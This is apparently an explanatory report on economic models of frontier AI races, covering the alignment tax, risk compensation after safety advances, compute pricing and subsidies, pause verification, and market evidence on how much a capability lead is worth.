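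Faster detection does not always help when stopping is irreversible. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would each stop if the other did. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this of their own companies in January 2026. If firms learn of a rival's stop very slowly, there is an equilibrium where both continue until disaster. If they learn of it quickly, both always stop eventually, and the average delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag.

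The results change when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop will probably do so. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because the rival can soon notice and follow. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which can destroy the equilibrium where both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns if detection becomes fast enough.

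A detection system that works at the start of a pause may become inadequate later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries halt capability research while their computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly restarts research can therefore catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the leader if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarted two years later. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement requires a response time of at least 6.9 months, so the countries can sustain it for only 18.9 months.

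Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Verified safety research by both countries extends it to 25.5 months, because the research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less valuable. None of these changes alone would be enough for the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in its *Plan A*. The figures come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative rate of progress, so they are weak evidence of how long a real agreement would last. The mechanism applies more generally, because it requires only that computing power keep growing while capability does not.

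### More than two firms, and safety that firms can speed up

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, but several laboratories now compete at the frontier, and other models suggest that additional firms make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that each laboratory races harder when it has more rivals, because it bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed adds. Neither paper recalculates the pacing cutoffs for a larger group, so the limits of 15 and 30 percent should not be applied to a race among five laboratories.

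Gan's model also suggests that full openness could slow the race as well as help firms catch cheaters. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about building more capable systems, none could get ahead by racing. Each would also bear all the danger its own research added, since that research would advance everyone. In this idealised case, the laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication falls short of this because laboratories release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

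The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed is more restrictive. Under it, firms can't reduce the tax by doing more safety research, and neither racing nor pausing changes how quickly safety improves. Yet laboratories decide how much computing power to give to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a single laboratory under a regulator. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The laboratory still reaches each level of capability on the same date.

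## The view that cheaper safety is partly spent on speed

When research makes AI systems safer, a developer can either keep building the same kind of system at lower risk or build a more capable system that is as risky as the old one. A developer in a race has a reason to choose the more capable system, because it improves the chance of winning. Lowering the alignment tax might then make AI more capable without making it safer, which would weaken the case for such research.

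### Risk compensation and the performance boundary

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) offer an interactive model of this problem in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with them, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are just as risky as before.

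They propose that the answer is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster. In the model, each firm faces a tradeoff between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, and firms respond by choosing higher performance. Competition can push them so far that none of the safety gain remains.

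A small example shows how the whole gain can disappear. Suppose two laboratories each choose a performance level p, and each laboratory's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. If a laboratory wins, the odds that its system causes no disaster are A/p to 1, where A measures how effective its safety methods are. A higher A means a lower tax, because the laboratory gives up less performance for the same safety. As in the two-by-two race, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a disaster −1 to both laboratories.

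A laboratory that raises its performance by 1 percent against an equal rival raises its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point, but also makes its wins more dangerous. These two effects balance when the winner's system has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. A does not affect this figure. If A doubles, both laboratories double their performance and the risk stays at 25 percent.

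Trager and colleagues' model includes a performance boundary, a level beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Firms can convert better safety methods into more performance only until they reach this boundary. After that, better methods lower the risk. In the next table, the boundary is at a performance of 2. The careful laboratories consider a disaster as bad as a win is good, while the careless ones consider it no worse than losing.

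| Effectiveness of safety methods (A) | Careful: performance | Careful: risk | Careless: performance | Careless: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 25% | 2 | 25% |
| 12 | 2 | 14% | 2 | 14% |
| 24 | 2 | 8% | 2 | 8% |

For careful laboratories, a fourfold improvement from 1.5 to 6 does not increase safety, but the next doubling cuts the risk by almost half. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the app, where safety stays flat as the alignment tax falls, then rises once firms reach the boundary. Careless laboratories reach the boundary sooner, so they benefit from smaller improvements. Safety research may therefore help most when firms care little about safety, because such firms are already building the most capable systems they can.

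Better safety methods help even when the risk does not fall. In the example, laboratories produce four times the performance at the same risk, which is valuable if the winner's system turns out to be safe. But someone who funded the research to prevent a disaster would not have achieved that aim.

### When total risk can rise

In Trager and colleagues' model, a safety improvement can even raise the total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this result highly unlikely to apply in practice.

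The effect of better safety methods depends on how performance affects the odds of winning. In the example so far, a 10 percent improvement in performance has had the same effect on those odds at every level. Suppose instead that each extra point of performance multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 2.7, so that a 10 percent improvement helps more when performance is already high. Suppose also that the odds of safety fall with the square of performance. If A rises from 4 to 12, careful laboratories raise their performance from about 0.5 to 2, and the risk rises from 7 to 25 percent. Better safety methods lead them to perform at a level where the same percentage improvement does more to raise their odds of winning, which gives them more reason to compete harder.

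If the improvement worked only for weaker systems, it would give laboratories no reason to build stronger ones. Safety research could also move the boundary by leading researchers to new ways of improving performance, which the app does not model. Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation in that case too, but less than when firms are far from the boundary.

### A race in which performance costs money

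In practice, performance probably becomes more expensive gradually instead of hitting a wall. Jensen and colleagues represent this by making laboratories buy computing power at a price r per unit. Laboratory i uses an amount X_p of this compute for performance and X_s for safety, which produce

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the laboratory is at safety and performance, respectively. The exponents α and β are compute elasticities. If β is 0.5, for instance, 1 percent more compute raises performance by about 0.5 percent. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural network performance tends to follow such power laws, though they had much less evidence that safety does.

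The exponent θ measures the size of the alignment tax. Raising performance by 1 percent lowers s by about θ percent, so the laboratory needs more safety compute to stay equally safe. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe, and if θ is negative, it is easier.

The value of s is the odds that a laboratory causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance. In the main version, every laboratory can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The probability P that none does is the product of s/(1 + s) over all laboratories. A laboratory's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. Its expected payoff is

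P × q − (1 − P) × C − r(X_s + X_p),

where C is what a disaster costs it, compared with a prize worth 1. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

### Whether dearer compute makes the race safer

Proposals to slow AI development often involve making compute scarcer or more expensive. In this model, a higher price makes laboratories spend less compute on both performance and safety, so the effect on risk could go either way. Jensen and colleagues find that, between identical laboratories, dearer compute makes the outcome safer if and only if

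θ > α/β.

To see where this cutoff comes from, substitute the formula for performance into the formula for safety:

s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ).

If a laboratory multiplies its compute for both safety and performance by c, its system's safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is above α/β, this exponent is negative, so using more compute for both makes the system less safe, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it.

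Laboratories could respond to a price change by dividing their compute differently, however. Jensen and colleagues solved for the equilibrium numerically, but for two identical laboratories the payoffs also give the answer directly. Each laboratory buys safety compute until 1 percent more is worth exactly what it costs, and does the same for performance compute:

r × X_s = P × α × (1/2 + C)/(1 + s)

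r × X_p = P × β × [1/4 − θ(1/2 + C)/(1 + s)].

The 1/4 is the gain from a better chance of winning, and the term after it is the loss from a more dangerous system. Dividing one equation by the other removes the price, so the ratio of safety compute to performance compute depends only on s. When θ equals α/β, s depends only on that compute ratio and the fixed productivities, so the price of compute has no effect on safety.

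When both elasticities are 0.5, the cutoff is 1. The next table shows results from these equations when C is 1 and each laboratory starts with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, so the total risk starts at 19 percent.

| Size of the tax (θ) | Risk if compute costs ten times as much | Risk at the starting price | Risk if compute costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.1% | 19% | 13.6% |
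| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 17.5% | 19% | 20.0% |

A tenfold change in the price of compute has only a modest effect when θ is 1.5, because laboratories that fear a disaster stop adding performance when it becomes too dangerous. Below the cutoff, making compute expensive backfires, because laboratories cut safety work that would have more than offset the danger from their extra performance.

It is uncertain which side of the cutoff real systems are on. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study as a possible sign that safety can keep up. In that study, language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as those trained to be helpful. This is weak evidence about controlling much more capable systems, which may be harder to make safe for reasons that did not arise in 2022.

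### How much of a breakthrough laboratories spend

In the same equations, suppose that θ is 1, both elasticities are 0.5, the total risk is 19 percent, and a breakthrough in safety research doubles A. If laboratories did not change their spending, the risk would fall to 10.2 percent. But if C is 1, they cut their safety compute by 23 percent and raise their performance compute by 51 percent, so the risk falls only to 13.9 percent.

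| Cost of a disaster (C) | Risk after the breakthrough | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8% | 29% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 15.1% | 56% |

Every row starts from a risk of 19 percent, so the laboratories with more to fear from a disaster start with less effective safety methods. They lose more of the gain because the danger was holding their performance down, while the others were limited mainly by the cost of compute. This agrees with Trager and colleagues' finding about careless firms. Compensation is only partial here because every further step in performance takes more compute, and the cost of that compute starts to restrain laboratories well before they reach any absolute limit.

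### Subsidies to one racer

A government or cloud provider could also offer cheap compute to one laboratory. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount brings the probability of a safe outcome as close to 1 as desired, provided that a disaster would do serious harm. The favoured laboratory can spend its cheap compute on safety because it no longer has to worry about rivals. This result assumes a fixed prize. If the laboratory also valued performance for its own sake, or wanted to finish sooner, it might still accept some risk of disaster.

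Smaller discounts raise safety less reliably. A modest discount for one of two equal laboratories lowers safety unless θ is low. When one laboratory is better at producing performance, the best recipient also depends on θ. If θ is low and every laboratory can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because helping the leader would widen the gap and push the weaker one to cut corners. If θ is moderately high, it is better to help the leader, because a more secure leader can put more into safety. In one example, where the leader is twice as productive and the discount halves the price of safety, subsidising neither laboratory is safest at the highest values of θ.

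Subsidizing the less cautious laboratory is sometimes safer than subsidizing the more cautious one. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the laboratories disagree about how easy safety is to achieve. Helping the one that thinks safety is hard works best if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If they differ only moderately, helping the less cautious one can be safer, because a lead reduces its temptation to cut corners and the cautious laboratory would cut fewer corners to catch up.

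Jensen and colleagues tested these claims at many parameter values but did not prove them. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising as a way to improve safety. A discount for laboratories that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, since a laboratory that spent all the savings on performance would lose the discount.

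### Deploying now or waiting for a safer version

In the models so far, laboratories can adjust their performance by small amounts. A government deciding whether to deploy a new weapon has fewer options, and a slight improvement in safety can change its decision completely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gain technical knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. At the highest of three knowledge levels, the technology becomes completely safe.

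A state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster and −e if it loses the race, where e, its enmity, is less than 1. Suppose two states are level and knowledge grows slowly. If both wait for the safe version, each loses the race half the time, for an average payoff of −e/2. A state that breaks away and keeps deploying the less capable version until it either succeeds or causes a disaster risks a payoff of −1. Both can therefore keep waiting only if the chance that these repeated deployments end in disaster is at least e/2.

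With an enmity of 0.3, that limit is 15 percent. At a risk of 16 percent, both states can wait, and no disaster occurs. If safety research lowers the risk to 14 percent, neither state will wait, and the total risk jumps from zero to 14 percent. Further research then reduces the total risk steadily, but it stays above zero until the technology is completely safe.

The same thing can happen when states choose between a less capable and a more capable version. In Stafford and colleagues' main example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and deploying a version less capable than the most capable one a state can build carries a 5 percent risk. The states' choices depend on the risk of deploying that most capable version.

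| Risk of the most capable version | When states deploy it |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Never, until one of them reaches the safe level |
| About 17% to 20% | Only if the state behind catches up |
| Below about 17% | At every point in the race |

At the 20 percent boundary, two states that are level in the race switch from the less capable version to the more capable one. In the example, this raises the probability of disaster from about 9 to about 21 percent. To bring it back to 9 percent, researchers would have to cut the risk of the most capable version to about 8 percent. A safety advance that cut that risk only to 15 percent would have made the race more dangerous.

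These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so they do not depend on the states failing to coordinate. Stafford and colleagues prove that the reversal occurs when the states are level, under certain conditions on the less capable version, and their calculations suggest that it also occurs when one state is ahead. The reversal persists when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when there are more than two states.

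Lowering enmity between states never raises the total risk in the model, but it does make them more cautious, which leaves more room for a safety advance to increase deployment. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous technology, in which case making it safer reduces the risk directly, as it does for the careless laboratories at the performance boundary.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy such weapons while substantial risks remain. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until they can greatly reduce the risk, or should work on making a less powerful alternative safer. This advice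 is hard to follow, since researchers would have to know how close governments were to deployment. Withholding results could also do harm if governments were going to deploy anyway.

In this model, helping a state that is behind can reduce the danger if enmity is high and the state's existing technology is reasonably effective. Such a state may gamble on a version it barely understands, but once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. If enmity is low, or the lagging state's technology is too weak to win, that state does better to wait, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

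### When more resources make firms safer

Giving every firm more resources lets it increase both speed and safety, so the risk of catastrophe could rise or fall. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number of firms, more resources lower the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe when it arrives, and above that number they raise it.

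At the critical number, the expected value of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative for the firms. Above that number, they keep racing because a catastrophe would harm them even if they held back, as it would the states in Tan's model.

An earlier version helps explain why both changes happen at the same point. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) assumes that firms finish at random times and that the danger depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. If firms also care more about the near future than the distant future, those that expect AGI to benefit them have a reason to favour speed, while those that expect it to harm them have a reason to delay it by favouring safety. Extra resources shorten the wait, which weakens both reasons. Firms that expect to benefit therefore shift towards safety, and firms that expect to be harmed shift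 towards speed.

A limit on compute could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda, speaking to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the number of laboratories is fixed, so the cutoff depends on the technology instead. A regulator would need to know how quickly safety becomes harder and whether firms still expect to gain from AGI, and both would be hard to measure.

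### Why compensation is usually partial

The main reply to this view is that risk compensation usually offsets only part of a safety gain. Modeling Cooperation accepts this for most activities, citing seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but expects competition to make compensation stronger in AI. In Gan's calibrated race, laboratories also respond to more safety work by speeding up, but the risk still falls.

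The economist Sam Peltzman, whose research on seat belts suggested a large offset, told Chicago Booth that critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the size of the response in particular cases. Motor racing is a better comparison for AI than ordinary driving because the drivers compete. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, where the same drivers race on the same tracks as their cars change. It found that drivers became more reckless as the cars became safer. According to Jayski's *Study* (2007), this led to more accidents but fewer injuries, so the offset was partial.

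In Formula One, however, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Competition can thus produce a partial or a full offset. Neither sport shows how large the offset would be in AI, where much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the race.

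In the models, how much of a safety gain laboratories keep depends mostly on the cost of extra performance. They can give up the entire gain for more performance if it is free, and they keep the entire gain if it is prohibitively expensive. Armstrong and colleagues' optimistic results depend on an extreme version of the second case, in which teams cannot buy capability at all and so cannot spend the savings from a lower tax on it.

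The contest also matters because it determines the risk that laboratories return to. In the example with a performance boundary, doubling the contest sensitivity would lead careful laboratories to accept a risk of 50 percent instead of 25 percent, as long as they stayed below the boundary.

A rule can limit performance where no natural boundary does. If a regulator held careful laboratories' performance at 1 in the same example, doubling the effectiveness of their safety methods from 3 to 6 would lower the risk from 25 to 14 percent. Without the rule, the laboratories would double their performance and the risk would not change.

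## How much a small lead is worth

The four views differ first on how much a small lead is worth. In Han and colleagues' model, speed alone decides who wins, while in other models a slightly slower laboratory can win by luck. Gan covers the whole range with a parameter called contest sensitivity (κ) and calculates how fast laboratories would race at different values of it.

### A contest over arrival dates

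In Gan's model, each of N laboratories chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories that put half their compute into capability research take 18 months to get through this period, and the chance of a catastrophe during that time is 75 percent.

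Delay reduces this danger because safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at each later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

A laboratory that finishes at date T wins a commercial prize with probability

e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the laboratories).

Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against any one rival by e^κ. Only the gaps between arrival dates matter, so if every laboratory finished a month sooner, nobody's odds would change. With κ at 0.075 per month, the value Gan uses, a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

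The winner receives the prize, Π, and every laboratory keeps a business worth B, whether it wins or loses. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the prize and all the businesses. The prize share, π = Π/(Π + NB), is the fraction of the industry's total value that depends on who wins. Gan sets it at a half, so with three laboratories the winner gets four times as much as each loser. The discount rate, r, is 0.25 percent a month.

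### When a racing laboratory accepts one more month

If three laboratories were level and one delayed finishing by a month, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which would lower the expected value of its stake by about 2.5 percent. Discounting would lower that value by another 0.25 percent. The delay would reduce the danger from the laboratory's own systems, but those systems produce only a third of the total danger.

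Gan measures the benefit by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. A fall of 1 percent means a fall of 0.01, which makes survival about 1 percent more likely than it was. Let V be the fall if every laboratory took one more month. A single laboratory that waits achieves only V/N, and the wait costs it r in discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N in expected prize money. It therefore accepts the month only if

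V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. For three racing laboratories it is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If a common rule set one pace for all three, the hurdle would be only r, because a shared delay does not change who wins and the industry as a whole gets the full benefit of the lower danger. The next table compares four cases. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the third row.

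| Case | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, and speed does not affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate choices, and each laboratory bears all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| An ordinary race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

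In this calibration, each extra month of delay prevents less danger than the one before. Laboratories keep delaying until another month is no longer worth it, so there is no single size of tax at which they switch from careful to careless. With a higher κ, they stop delaying sooner.

Removing the contest lowers the risk by 63 points, most of the 69 that a common rule achieves. If each laboratory already bore all the danger it added, the risk would be 33 percent, and removing the contest would lower it by only another 27 points. The reduction is smaller because laboratories that ignore most of the danger they create respond more strongly to the prize. If we average the effects of removing the contest first and removing it second, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the 69-point reduction. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of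 75.

### More rivals, or a more decisive lead

The outcome is very sensitive to κ and the number of laboratories. Each row of the next table changes one feature of Gan's baseline, listed in the first column.

| Race | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories (baseline) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
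| Four laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| κ half as large | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| κ twice as large | 15.8% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Laboratories that put 95 percent of their compute into capability research have reached the limit, because the other 5 percent is reserved for safety. Adding a fifth laboratory therefore changes nothing. These figures assume that an extra laboratory does not add danger merely by existing. If each one does, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises with every laboratory from one to five.

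The hurdle depends on κ and π only through their product, so halving the prize share π lowers the risk to 49 percent, just as halving κ does. Making second place more valuable therefore reduces racing as effectively as luck does.

One laboratory cannot reduce the risk much by taking on the alignment tax alone. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

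Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. Audits might still lead to more safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall to 54 percent in a race, but to 4 percent under a common rule on speed.

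More productive safety research has a similar limit. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge and laboratories kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For productivity improvements of 25 to 100 percent, faster racing offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

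### Where the value of 0.075 comes from

To fit κ, Gan assumes that racing laboratories would put half their compute into capability research, then finds the value that would make them do so. Most of the other targets come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The example has three companies, an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover at full speed, and a 40 percent chance under a strict safety regime. The group gives these numbers only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

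The fitted value of κ depends mainly on how dangerous the race is assumed to be. At a full-speed risk of 75 percent, one more month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent, so only a valuable lead can explain why laboratories refuse to wait. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the extra month would cut the hazard by only 1.7 percent. Gan's formula then gives a κ of about 0.01, so a year's lead improves a laboratory's odds by only an eighth. Customers are equally loyal in both cases, so the difference in κ comes entirely from the assumed danger.

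The assumed racing speed determines only the product of κ and π, so the value of κ also depends on the prize share. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, κ would have to be 0.15 to produce the same race.

No value of κ works in some plausible scenarios, such as a takeoff of less than about 13 months. In a nine-month takeoff, the same danger is concentrated in fewer months, so a laboratory avoids more of it by speeding up. A laboratory whose rivals use 50 percent of their compute for research would then do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the 13-month threshold is well inside the range the group considers likely.

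The calibration also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and each laboratory's disregard for most of the danger it adds are then enough to push research above 50 percent even without a contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers gave median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although they were not assuming a full-speed takeoff. The fit also fails if a 12-month pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from using powerful systems rather than building stronger ones.

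These failures do not mean laboratories would stop racing. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, they put as much compute as they can into research, and the risk is 77 to 79 percent. With a 36-month takeoff, they put in 33 percent, and the risk is 66 percent.

### How far apart the developers are

A better estimate of κ would start from real leads. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

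The gap in scores is also small. According to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page listing one researcher's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is worth less than two months of progress. The lead may not be real, since the uncertainty range for a single model's score can be 10 points wide. Fable 5.1 was ahead by three points on software engineering tests.

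Developers outside the leading group are further behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. The lag is longer on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and at about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

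Public tests probably make these gaps look too small. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, so a follower may catch up on the test before it catches up in general ability.

A three-month alignment tax is longer than most recent leads at the top. If the leading laboratory alone accepted that delay, it would usually lose first place but stay ahead of most open-weight and Chinese competitors. How much this would hurt the laboratory depends on how customers respond.

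### Whether customers stay with the first

OpenAI had the first widely used chatbot and a one-year lead with GPT-4, but it did not keep its share of the business market. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed companies that use language models. OpenAI's share of their usage fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent in 2025, when Anthropic had 32 percent and Google 20 percent. In April 2026 Anthropic also passed OpenAI among American businesses that pay through the expense management company Ramp. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 34.4 percent of these businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3 percent for OpenAI's.

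OpenAI, the early leader, is still ahead by other measures. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large firms by a16z, another venture capital firm, found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of the firms' spending on models, though its share was slipping. The surveys need not conflict, since Menlo Ventures measured usage and a16z measured spending. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Claude's usage among consumers had risen by more than 40 percent but remained far behind ChatGPT's.

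A leader can lose half its market share without losing many customers, because the market is growing quickly. Business spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion between November 2024 and mid-2025, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, a press release about the Menlo Ventures survey. Only 11 percent of the teams surveyed had changed provider. In February, Ramp (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4 percent of their business customers a month, and it also concluded that Anthropic was not growing by taking customers from OpenAI. OpenAI's early lead won it the first buyers, but most buyers had not yet arrived. If the market stops growing while customers remain reluctant to switch, a lead at that point could be worth more than OpenAI's was.

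That reluctance may already be fading. By May 2026, Ramp reported that 52 percent of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both, and that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Managers told Axios that they avoid long commitments to one model so they can change providers easily (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026).

Usage records help check what companies tell surveys. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses customer data from Microsoft's cloud service and data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. The most-used model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had only a fifth of the market four months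 earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

But turnover among models overstates turnover among the companies that make them. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly replaced older Sonnet models and took little business from rivals. Even customers that used several models usually gave more than 90 percent of their work to one of them. OpenRouter attracts young technology firms and makes switching unusually easy, so its customers are probably less loyal than most.

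For much of the market, a lead in capability matters little. Customers use models well below the frontier for translation and role-play, while programmers tend to choose models close to it. Price can matter more than capability, and according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), it is becoming a decisive advantage for many users. But Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models handled less than 30 percent of the text on OpenRouter, even though they cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence.

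### The contest sensitivity that this evidence supports

Gan's formula can turn these market shares into rough values of κ. If a developer with a lead of L months ends up with R times a rival's share, κ is ln(R)/L. The next table applies this to four comparisons. It treats market share as the chance of winning the prize and attributes the whole difference in share to the lead.

| Comparison | Lead | Outcome | Implied κ per month |
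|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against Anthropic and Google, business usage in 2025 | 12 months | 25% against an average of 26% | About 0 |
| OpenAI against two rivals that split the rest equally, large firms' spending | 12 months | 56% against 22% each | 0.08 |
| Closed against open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025 | 3 months | Over 70% against under 30% | At least 0.28 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic against six Chinese companies, AI revenue | 7 months | About 30 times as much per company | 0.49 |

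The three-month lead in the third row is Epoch AI's average for October 2025. The revenue figures come from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two lower values are the better guide to a race between leading laboratories, which sell similar products to the same customers. They suggest a κ between zero and about 0.08, so Gan's 0.075 is near the top of the range. The two higher values probably include much more than the effect of a lead. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they and the Chinese companies largely serve different customers. Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers may also choose closed models for reasons that tests of intelligence do not measure. Even the lower values are based on a single early leader, OpenAI, whose brand and partnership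 with Microsoft may have helped it as much as its one-year lead.

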